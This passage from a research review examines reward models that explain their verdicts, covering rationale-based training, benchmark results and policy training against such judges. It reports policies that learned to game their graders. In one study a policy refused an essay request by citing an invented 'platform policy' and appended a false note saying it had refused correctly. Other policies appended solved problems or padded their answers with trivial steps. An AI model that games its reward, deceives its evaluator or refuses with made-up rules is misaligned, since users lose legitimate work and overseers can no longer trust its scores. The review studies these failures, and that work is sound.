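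With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.372 on HelpSteer3. On the creative texts it reached 0.253, barely above the untrained model's 0.239, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to a new kind of text and new annotators. One-sided praise fell to 0.05 percent of reasons. But the checklists contain only faults, which praise alone can rarely match, so the model may just have learned their style.

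The combined reward also improved accuracy, with the 30B model scoring 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and 82.0 percent on JudgeBench. Averaged over the two tests, the gain over training on verdicts alone was 4.3 points for the 30B model and 6.1 for a 14B model. On JudgeBench, the gains were 6.3 and 9.1 points respectively, although the paper's text gives both as more than seven. The 30B model's largest gain on JudgeBench was in programming, where its accuracy rose from 76.2 to 95.2 percent, a difference of eight of the 42 pairs.

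Both test sets mostly measure whether a model can identify the correct answer, and a model that has learned to look for faults should do well on them. During training on HelpSteer3, however, the two versions chose the annotators' preferred answer almost equally often. Better reasons therefore seem to have helped on new problems with checkable answers, but not with predicting the human choices in the training data. The comparison also leaves out the untrained Qwen3 models, so it doesn't show whether verdict-only training helped less on JudgeBench or made the models worse.

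### Pairs without human comments

Few preference collections include comments as detailed as HelpSteer3's, and most have only labels. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for every training pair. For HelpSteer3, the model merges the annotators' comments into one text. For the other collections, it is given the label and explains why the preferred answer might be better.

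During training, GPT-OSS-120B checks whether the reward model's explanation names the same decisive points as the reference. The reward is 1 if the explanation passes and the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. The reward model never reads the reference, so the label can't leak into its input. But because the reference is written from the label, it may be a rationalisation. Gemini is instructed to justify the label with minor factors such as tone or brevity if the answers do not differ in substance, so it would give a reason even for a vote cast at random.

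RM-NLHF, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses only human comments as references. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the annotators' comments and from the model's explanation, then calculates an F1 score. This score combines the share of human arguments the model found with the share of the model's arguments that match a human one. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a fixed bonus if the F1 score is above 0.5.

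When a pair has no comments, a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus from the pair and the explanation. It learns this from the pairs that have comments, and it has to keep learning as the reward model trains, because the reward model's explanations change. A MetaRM trained only in advance became less accurate as training went on. Giving the bonus only on pairs with comments did worse than giving no bonus at all, which Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

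They also checked whether this requires human comments. They labelled 49 explanations as sound or unsound and had language models do the same. GPT-5 mini's labels matched theirs for 49 percent of the explanations when it assessed them directly, but for 86 percent when it compared the explanations' core arguments with the annotators'. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73 and 92 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that models judge explanations much more reliably when they can compare them with human reasons.

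### How EnGRICH scores an explanation

*EnGRICH* trains one model to write a list of points that a good explanation of a given pair of answers should cover, and another to check explanations against the list. The list writer starts by imitating lists that Qwen3.7-Max extracted from human comments on 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. It sees only the prompt and the two answers, so it can also write lists for the other 48,000 training pairs, which have no comments.

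The checker marks each point on the list as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these marks, the explanation's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list has five points, and the explanation gets three right, omits one and gets one wrong. The score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Omitting the wrong point would have raised the score to 6/8 = 0.75, and getting it right would have raised it to 8/9 = 0.89. In this case, including a doubtful point raises the expected score only if the point has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right.

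The checker marks only the listed points, so it doesn't penalize false statements about anything else. RM-NLHF's F1 score is stricter here, because every argument that doesn't match a human one lowers it.

The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the explanation, and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the explanation score and λ is its weight. If λ were 0.5, a right verdict would earn 1.33 with the explanation above and 1.5 with a perfect one. The model can therefore learn from a group of eight right verdicts if their explanations have different scores, whereas it would learn nothing from that group under the plain verdict reward.

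If wrong verdicts could also earn the bonus, the model could get it by listing good reasons and then choosing either answer. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the model similarly began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues gave their bonus after wrong verdicts too, average accuracy over seven tests fell by 0.6 points. Withholding the bonus after wrong verdicts sacrifices little because, as they also found, explanations before wrong verdicts almost never contain the annotators' main points.

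EnGRICH also uses groups in which every verdict is wrong. It picks one of the failed explanations and shows the reward model the list and the checker's marks, but not the preference label. The reward model then writes a new explanation and verdict. If the new verdict is right, the new output replaces the failed one, and the model trains on it as if it had been written without help.

The list writer continues to learn during training. On pairs with human comments, it is trained to write lists that rank explanations in the same order as the list taken from those comments. On pairs without comments, it is trained only to write lists that score explanations with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Most pairs have no comments, so for most of the training data the "human" reasons are partly whatever points tend to accompany right verdicts.

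| Method | Source of the reference reasons | Reward for a right verdict | Pairs without human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | Human comments, split into points by a language model | 0 to 1, depending on matches and their order | Not used |
| R-Align | Gemini 3 Pro, using human comments where they exist | 1 if the explanation passes, otherwise 0 | Gemini 3 Pro writes reasons from the label |
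| RM-NLHF | Human comments | 1, plus a fixed bonus for a match | MetaRM predicts the bonus |
| EnGRICH | Lists by a model that first learned from human comments | 1, plus a bonus proportional to the score | The same model writes the lists |

### Gains in preference accuracy

All four groups also trained a model with the verdict reward alone. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, first for that model and then for the model also rewarded for its explanations. For rationale consistency, both models were trained only on pairs with comments.

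| Method and model size | HelpSteer3 | PPE human preference | LitBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, 14B | – | – | – | – | 83.6 → 86.7 | 70.0 → 79.1 |
| Rationale consistency, 30B | – | – | – | – | 84.9 → 87.1 | 75.7 → 82.0 |
| R-Align, 8B | 72.9 → 73.1 | 63.7 → 63.6 | – | 89.2 → 89.8 | – | – |
| R-Align, 14B | 75.5 → 76.3 | 65.7 → 65.7 | – | 88.1 → 92.0 | – | – |
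| RM-NLHF, 7B | 71.3 → 73.8 | – | 65.4 → 65.8 | 54.4 → 57.6 | – | – |
| EnGRICH, 4B | 75.2 → 77.1 | – | 63.3 → 65.7 | 62.3 → 65.4 | 73.8 → 75.1 | – |
| EnGRICH, 12B | 75.8 → 77.7 | – | 66.7 → 69.6 | 55.6 → 59.9 | 72.6 → 74.7 | – |

(R-Align's scores on RewardBench 2 are much higher than the others because Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into pairs.)

The first three columns show accuracy at predicting human preferences. Rewarding explanations for matching human reasons raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points on HelpSteer3, which all these models trained on, and by 0.4 to 2.9 points on LitBench's votes. R-Align did not change accuracy on PPE's human votes at either model size. The largest gains were on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, whose labels mostly depend on whether an answer is correct or follows instructions.

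The RM-NLHF paper's table reports an average improvement of 3.2 points over seven tests, but the individual scores in the table give an average improvement of only 1.9. EnGRICH improved the average over its own seven tests by 3.3 points for the 4B model and 2.9 points for the 12B model. The EnGRICH results are the best evidence so far that rewarding human reasons improves predictions of human preference, since both models improved on HelpSteer3 and LitBench.

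However, EnGRICH's lead at 12B was smaller over a model trained with DPO on the preference pairs, which scored 76.4 percent on HelpSteer3 and 69.3 on LitBench, against EnGRICH's 77.7 and 69.6. DPO also did better than GRPO with the verdict reward on these two tests. EnGRICH's advantage over DPO was larger at 4B and on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

*EnGRICH* also re-creates two of the earlier methods. RM-NLHF beat the verdict reward by 0.3 points at 4B and lost to it by 0.2 at 12B. The Qwen team's method lost by 0.1 and 0.8 points, but it could only use the 12,000 pairs with comments, while the verdict reward used all 60,000. Coming that close with a fifth of the pairs may mean that comments can replace many labels. A fair test would give the verdict reward the same 12,000 pairs. As with other re-creations, the two older methods may also have received less tuning than the new one.

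### Which part of EnGRICH helps

At 12B, roughly two of EnGRICH's three points of gain come from rewarding reasons, and the rest comes from the revised explanations in all-wrong groups. The average over the seven tests was 67.4 percent with the verdict reward, 69.3 percent with EnGRICH minus the revisions, and 70.3 percent with the full method.

The gain also depends on extending the reward beyond HelpSteer3. When EnGRICH rewarded reasons only on the pairs with comments, its average was 67.4 percent, the same as with verdicts alone. This fits the failure of RM-NLHF's mixture of rewards. When the list writer stopped learning after its initial training, the average fell to 66.7 percent, lower than with verdicts alone. Similarly, RM-NLHF's MetaRM worked better when it learned throughout.

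These two results leave some doubt about how much the human reasons contribute. On the 48,000 pairs without comments, the list writer's continued training depends only on which verdicts were right, so perhaps any second model that learned to recognise successful explanations would help. But accuracy also rose as the number of pairs with comments increased from zero to 12,000 while the preference labels stayed the same, so the comments seem to contribute something.

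Human comments worked better as a standard for judging the model's own explanations than as text to imitate. A 4B model trained to write HelpSteer3's comments averaged 61.4 percent, below the untrained model's 62.9. At 12B, imitation raised the average from 63.1 to 65.2 percent, still below the average from training with the verdict reward. These results are consistent with the poor results Ankner and colleagues had when they trained a scorer on a teacher's explanations.

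### Better explanations without better predictions

The explanations improved much more than accuracy did. Lai and colleagues measure the share of a model's correct verdicts whose explanations don't match the reference, which they call spurious correctness. For the 14B model, it was 46.9 percent on HelpSteer3 after verdict-only training and 29.2 percent after R-Align. On PPE's human votes, it fell from 45.7 to 26.9 percent, while accuracy stayed at 65.7 percent. The 8B model's rate on PPE fell from 47.4 to 34.9 percent, also without a gain in accuracy.

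Verdict-only training made the 14B model's explanations clearly worse, raising spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Spurious correctness hardly changed in the 8B model, so the deterioration that Wang, Liu and colleagues found may not happen in every model.

Among larger models too, better explanations did not always come with closer agreement with human votes. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations failed the comparison in only 1.6 percent of its right verdicts on PPE, but it agreed with just 62.7 percent of the votes. The untrained Qwen3-14B agreed with 65.2 percent, although its explanations failed in 36.9 percent of its right verdicts. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length, their explanations did better on this test but their accuracy fell slightly. GPT-5's failures fell from 19.6 to 6.9 percent, while its accuracy fell from 66.6 to 64.7 percent. People who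 vote in an arena may respond to length or style, which a conscientious explanation would tend to leave out.

EnGRICH improved both explanations and accuracy. Removing the reward for reasons from its 12B model's training lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points and raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable explanations from 17.1 to 25.8 percent. However, R-Align shows that better explanations don't guarantee more accurate predictions.

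### Language models as authors and graders

These measures of explanation quality depend heavily on language models. In R-Align's tests, Gemini 3 Pro both writes the reference explanations and judges whether other explanations match them, so its own near-perfect scores may mean only that it agrees with itself. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons, but argue that this matters little in practice because strong models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly agree with the references. However, strong models could agree with one another and still miss the reasons behind a human voter's choice.

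The human checks are small. People repeated Gemini's comparison on 53 explanations from HelpSteer3, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs well, with an F1 score of 0.90. This supports using Gemini as a grader when the reference summarises human comments. It doesn't test the references that Gemini wrote from a label alone, which include all those for PPE.

To check the measure of rationale consistency, Wang, Liu and colleagues inspected 93 checklists and found that they faithfully reflected the original comments. They also compared two graders, Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, and found that their scores for different models were almost perfectly correlated. This agreement rules out many random errors, but the two graders could still share a bias, for instance towards explanations phrased like the checklist.

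Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how well the explanations helped correct answers, a measure that doesn't depend on matching anyone's reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised a smaller model's answers and was told to make only the changes the explanations called for. On a set of programming problems, 87.2 percent of the revised answers were correct with RM-NLHF's explanations and 82.3 percent with explanations from the model trained on verdicts alone. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4 and 67.0 percent. Gemini could have noticed some errors itself, but it revised the answers in both cases, so RM-NLHF's explanations probably identified more real faults.

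### Whether the explanation causes the verdict

A reward model might pick B as soon as it has read the answers, then write reasons that the grader scores highly. Those reasons could match the annotators' perfectly without having affected the verdict. Conversely, o3-mini may have detected that the game's name was missing but not mentioned it. Comparing the model's written reasons with the annotators' can't show whether either of these things happened.

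Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps in written reasoning. They stopped a model after each step, had it continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The probability of its original answer didn't change the first time, but rose from about 52 to 94 percent the second time because the model had found a wrong sign.

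Language models that read such solutions were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. The best reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Models trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers, but on correct solutions they reached only 10 to 20 percent of the possible score. A grader that rewards a plausible reason therefore probably can't tell whether that reason influenced the verdict. But these results come from small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems, and no one has shown that they carry over to reward models.

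A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to preference prediction. A 1.7B model read anecdotes and judged whether the author had been in the wrong. At least one step of its reasoning mattered in 58 percent of responses. When the prompt suggested a verdict, that share fell to 15 percent, and the model nearly always followed the suggestion. In responses where no step mattered, the model's answer was apparently fixed before it began to reason. However, the measure doesn't count a step that the model would write every time, even if the verdict depends on it, so these figures may understate the role of the reasoning.

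Another way to test an explanation is to change the answers. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain the scores of scalar reward models. If the explanation for a higher score was that the answer gave a concrete example, they added an example to the lower-scoring answer and removed the one in the higher-scoring answer. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. Between 38 and 48 percent of the trained models' explanations passed both checks. Only 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's did, so the features in most of its explanations did not reliably affect the score.

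The same edits would show whether a generative reward model's verdict depends on the fault described in its explanation, but not whether writing about the fault made any difference, since the model might notice it either way. Testing that requires changing the explanation while keeping the answers the same. Du and colleagues cite tests of this general kind by Lanham and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues, which suggested that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, especially in larger models.

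Two results indicate that a reward model's explanation and verdict can be only loosely linked. The model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on reasons alone gave verdicts that contradicted its explanations, and LatentRM's scorer often ranked answers correctly when the written grades were wrong. Neither result shows how strongly an ordinary generative reward model relies on its explanation. In the advertisement example, an experimenter could edit o3's explanation to describe B, not A, as leaving out the game's name and exceeding the limit, then have the model give only its verdict. If o3 still chose B on most such pairs, it would be judging the answers directly. If it switched to A, the explanation would be affecting the verdict, and there would be a clear way for rewarding accurate reasons to improve predictions.

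## Training a policy against these reward models

Test sets contain answers that people or models wrote in advance. During policy training, the policy writes the answers, and each of the reward model's judgments changes what the policy writes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes this as a change of distribution: a reward model learns from one collection of prompts and answers, training moves the policy towards another, and accuracy on the first does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

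The change is also biased towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 ends with a sentence praising itself, and that the reward model always prefers such answers although they are worse. About 0.2 percent of random pairs contain exactly one of them, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and few test sets are large enough to reveal it. But because the reward model prefers these answers, training makes the policy write more of them. Once half of the policy's answers end this way, half of all pairs contain exactly one, and the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong.

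The damage is easy to measure in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. When no rule restricted the answer format, policies in *ScalePRM* (2025) appended an unrelated, already solved problem to their own solutions. The generative reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. When the reward also depended on the share of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many trivial steps.

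Nobody can check a preference this way, so most of the studies below use a larger language model as the final judge of the policy.

### A scaling study with stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested reward models that write explanations and reward models that don't, both as predictors and as trainers of a policy. They used Qwen3 models throughout and worked with *LitBench*'s pairs of Reddit stories. The experiment had four stages:

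1. A 32B model learned from readers' votes on 21,000 pairs and became the reference judge. It gives its verdict without an explanation, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. The reference judge relabelled about 21,800 other pairs.
3. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the reference judge's choices.
4. Each of these judges trained a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge rated the policy's stories.

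The smaller judges therefore never learned from readers directly, and their accuracy measures agreement with the reference judge. Half were answer-only judges, trained by imitation to produce the right letter. The rest were reasoning judges, trained by GRPO on the verdict reward with eight explanations per pair. Raychev and colleagues added a bonus for being right in both orders of the stories, but GRPO's reward scaling cancelled it.

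To train the policies they used online direct preference optimization. Just and colleagues had applied ordinary DPO to a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from that choice before writing the next stories. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the trainer discards the pair if the two verdicts contradict each other. The loss for a remaining pair is

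loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the story that the judge preferred, y⁻ is the other one, π is the policy's probability for a story, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy. If the policy starts as an exact copy, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. To bring the loss down to 0.13, β times the bracket has to reach 2. At β = 0.02, the main setting, the bracket must grow to 100, which for two stories of 1,000 tokens means an average shift of 0.05 per token in each log-probability. At β = 0.1, a bracket of 20 would be enough. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point before a pair loses its effect.

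### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Online training made a large difference to the reasoning judges' accuracy. At 4B, Raychev and colleagues compared four versions:

| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR, imitating its own successful explanations | 60.7% |
| Imitating explanations by Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

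The STaR result resembles that of Mahan and colleagues, who also found almost no gain from imitating successful explanations. After GRPO, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size, by varying margins. In *LitBench*, the model that explained its choices was less accurate than the one that didn't, but it had learned by imitating GPT-4.1. Explanations can evidently help a judge predict preferences between stories when it learns to write the explanations through reinforcement learning, at least if the preferences are a language model's.

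The ranking reversed when the judges were used to train policies. Raychev and colleagues used the reference judge to compare stories from different stages of training and converted the results to Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on another scale. The answer-only judge produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points, which corresponds to winning 67 percent of comparisons.

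| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at the peak | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the limited number of comparisons between stories. They don't cover variation between training runs, because each result comes from a single run. Ratings also fluctuate within a run. In a separate comparison of 4B judges, one policy gained 128 points between steps 450 and 460 while another lost 76. A peak is the best of about 47 such snapshots, so the two leads of 41 points are weak evidence. The average of each run's five best snapshots is less sensitive to these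 fluctuations, and it was also higher with the answer-only judge in seven of eight settings, by 107 points on average.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by 130 points on average against 60 for the others. In the separate comparison of 4B judges, the reasoning judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502. This divergence is the usual sign of overoptimisation. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130, the 4B policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. Larger policies may exploit a judge's errors sooner, which would also be consistent with the smallest policy being the one exception in the table.

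Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, the most accurate one did not produce the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 percent. Training against the step-250 version, which was 79.2 percent accurate, produced a better policy than training against the final version.

Using a larger judge helped more reliably. With a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge produced the highest peak rating, so a judge can usefully be larger than the policy it trains, although among reasoning judges the 8B version did slightly better than the 14B one. Letting the policy move further from its starting point also helped. With an answer-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to 1,122.

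### Whether reasoning caused the reversal

Raychev and colleagues stress that the two kinds of judge differ in training as well as in format, and one of their comparisons suggests that the training matters. When they trained policies with an untrained Qwen3-4B as the judge, which has the same weights whether it reasons or not, the reasoning judge's policy reached the higher peak, at 542 against 476. After both judges had been trained, the order reversed, with the reasoning judge's policy peaking at 803 and the answer-only judge's at 961. These are single runs too, but they give no sign that writing an explanation in itself harms a judge. Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO, which rewards only the verdict, may produce explanations that lead to the right labels on the training pairs but become unreliable on the policy's new stories. Training an answer-only judge with GRPO on the same reward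 would help to separate the effects of format and training.

A short calculation shows how a more accurate judge could do more harm. Let Δ stand for the bracket in the DPO loss, with the better story taken as y⁺. A correct label gives a loss of −log sigmoid(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −log sigmoid(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by

β × ∇Δ

so the effect of a mistake depends on the direction and size of ∇Δ for that particular pair. If one judge's mistakes are scattered over very different pairs, their effects may partly cancel out. If another judge makes fewer mistakes but they all favour stories with a twist ending, the effects add up. Raychev and colleagues did not have the data to measure whether this happened.

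The choice of reference judge is a more serious problem. The reference judge belongs to the same family as the other judges and gives its verdicts without reasoning, so it and the answer-only judges may share preferences that readers don't have. Raychev and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-235B, compare the peak stories for two of the settings. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. But the original ratings for these two settings imply that the reference judge would have chosen that policy about 60 times. The 95 percent interval for the second judge ends at 63 percent, or about 50 cases, so its choices evidently don't show an advantage that large.

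The stories themselves are another reason for caution. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94 percent of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A reader of several stories would probably notice the repetition, but the judge can't because it is given only one pair at a time.

### Policies that deceived the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment at Meta and Yale and got the opposite ranking. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it answers and graded responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters to predict these grades. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning before being trained with GRPO. They also used GRPO to train three policies of 4B to 8B parameters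 for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a judge that only gave a grade eventually scored well with that judge and badly with the reference judge. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it. When policies were trained against 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's grades kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

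Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy had learned to deceive both judges. One prompt asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. An 8B Llama policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and invented a rule forbidding exactly this request. The reference judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them. Adding warnings about the strategy to the judge's instructions did not help.

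The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of a baseline model, the same 8B policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. A policy trained by a judge that compares pairs of answers learned instead to add its own requirements to the user's request and meet them. GPT-4.1 then marked the other answer down for ignoring those requirements. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

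The experiment therefore shows that reasoning judges trained policies that the reference judge liked, but not that these policies were better. It also contains a clear example of accuracy failing to predict the result:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) | Policy's grades from the reference judge late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grade only | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, grade only, with rubrics by the reference judge | 89.7 | Fall |
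| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation and then GRPO | 89.3 | Rise |

The judge in the third row is the most similar to Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, which were also trained with GRPO without imitating a teacher. In both studies, the policy comes to exploit this kind of judge. The judge in the last row learned to reason like the reference judge, so it may make the same mistakes. If so, a policy that found a way to get undeservedly high scores from one would also get them from the other.

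Longer reasoning strengthened the effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning from the reference judge, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982. Both versions agreed less with the reference judge, and the policies trained against them earned lower grades.

In both studies, the winning judges had the same format as the reference judge. Sharing a format was not enough, because reasoning judges trained by GRPO alone failed under a reference judge that also reasons. But a reference judge of either kind seems too similar to the judges it is supposed to assess, and neither study reports that human raters compared the policies' answers.

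### Turning a verdict into a reward

Online DPO only requires knowing which answer won, but GRPO requires a number for each answer, and an explanation can make that number less useful. In the usual method, the reward model compares the new answer with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability of the new answer's letter. But once the model has written that A is better, it will almost certainly choose "A". Any answer that beats the reference, narrowly or easily, then gets a reward close to 1, so the rewards hardly distinguish between these answers.

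Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested a way around this. They trained scalar and generative reward models on HelpSteer3's labels, and gave the generative ones the annotators' comments as well. For the new reward, the generative model compares the policy's answers to a prompt with one another, and each answer earns a point for every win. In a variant, the answers compete against a fixed set written by a reference policy. The table shows the results with 8B reward models, for a policy that reasons before answering:

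| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
| Probability of the verdict, no explanation | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 |
| Probability of the verdict, after an explanation | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins among the policy's own answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against fixed answers, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

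The second and third rows show hardly any effect of explanations. Across two sizes of reward model, two kinds of policy and these three benchmarks, the version without explanations was ahead in nine of twelve comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points. Using a count of wins as the reward helped much more, but the main comparison doesn't include this reward for a model that answers immediately, so the gain may have nothing to do with explanations. The scalar model was also trained without the annotators' comments, so even the generative models' small lead over it could come from extra supervision.

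### How the experiments differ

Four studies compare policies trained with and without a judge's explanations:

| Study | Prompts | Judge without explanations | Policy training | Evaluator | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues | Stories | Generative, trained by imitation | Online DPO, about 460 steps | 32B judge that doesn't reason | Without explanations in 7 of 8 settings |
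| Liu, Yu and colleagues | General instructions | Generative, trained by imitation | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | 120B judge that reasons | With explanations, by deceiving the evaluator |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Open-ended tasks | Generative, reasoning removed | GRPO on 7,500 prompts | Chat benchmarks | No clear difference |
| Lee and colleagues | Mathematics, science, code, safety, general | Scalar | GRPO, 100 steps | Qwen3.7-plus | With explanations, in 58.5 percent of comparisons |

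The most favourable honest result, for LatentRM, comes from the shortest training and a comparison with a scalar baseline, and many of the prompts had answers that a judge can check. Critique-out-Loud's gain came from best-of-16 selection without training the policy, so the policy could exploit the reward model only by chance. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, the deceptive strategy took hold after about 700 steps, by which point Raychev and colleagues' main measurements had ended. The results are therefore compatible with explanations helping early in training and on checkable tasks, but no study has varied training length and domain while keeping everything else the same.

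### Judges with better reasons

If reasoning judges are exploitable because they are trained only on verdicts, judges that also learn to give sound reasons should train better policies. Lai and colleagues tested this with their R-Align judges. The policy, Qwen3-8B, received a reward of +1 when the judge ranked its answer above another model's and −1 otherwise, with a length limit to stop it from winning by writing more. The table gives the policy's average score on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation. The average before this training was 53.9.

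| Training of the judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict reward only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts had raised the 8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 percent, but the policy trained against it did slightly worse than the one trained against the untrained judge. Compared with verdict-only training, R-Align improved the policy by about two points at both sizes but hardly improved the judge's accuracy at predicting human preferences.

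Lai and colleagues got the idea from an earlier comparison of Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, another generative reward model. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points on HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward continued to rise. On HelpSteer3, 59 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with explanations that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

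Across seven judges, Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's average, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the test set, while the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a matching explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But seven judges is a small sample, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast. Without it, the published scores on HelpSteer3 give a correlation of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the combined measure. The combined measure may still be the better predictor, and it would have flagged RRM-32B, but accuracy also predicted the policy's average fairly well for the other six judges.

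Wang, Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage on Arena-Hard. Their policy, which started from a 30B Qwen model, scored 41.1 percent on creative writing before reinforcement learning and 69.1 percent after training with a judge rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts. A policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts scored about seven points lower. The researchers suggest that creative prompts contain hidden requirements, such as a word limit, which a judge checks more carefully after learning to give reasons. The refusing policy also scored very well on this section of the benchmark, so the score alone doesn't establish that the stories improved.

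Both studies show that better explanations make a reasoning judge more useful in training, but neither included an answer-only judge, so they don't show that a reasoning judge would beat one. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) combines the approaches for stories. Its judge first imitates selected explanations, then learns by GRPO from the verdict reward, and is then used to train a story-writing policy.

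### What developers report

Researchers at Meta, StepFun and Alibaba took part in the experiments above, but those experiments don't show how the companies train the models they release. DeepSeek described some of its own practice in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It used DeepSeek-V3 as a generative reward model for the model's own answers to open-ended questions, taking several votes on each answer. Using six votes raised the model's RewardBench average from 87.0 to 89.6 percent. The largest gain was in the reasoning section, from 84.3 to 89.2 percent.

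*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a prompt for a judge that compares two answers. The judge must answer the question itself, compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes before considering whether they are helpful, relevant, concise and, where appropriate, creative. RM-R1 uses a similar method for reasoning tasks but not for ordinary chat. Answering first should help most when a question has a correct answer, and less with a story, where the judge's own attempt is only one of many good ones.

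## The cost of sampling explanations

A reward model that writes explanations has to sample them during its own training and whenever it judges an answer. Policy training has to wait while the reward model writes. A scalar reward model avoids this extra compute and delay because it samples no explanations. Studies rarely report the full compute and time that sampling takes, but their published settings allow some estimates.

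### Training the reward model

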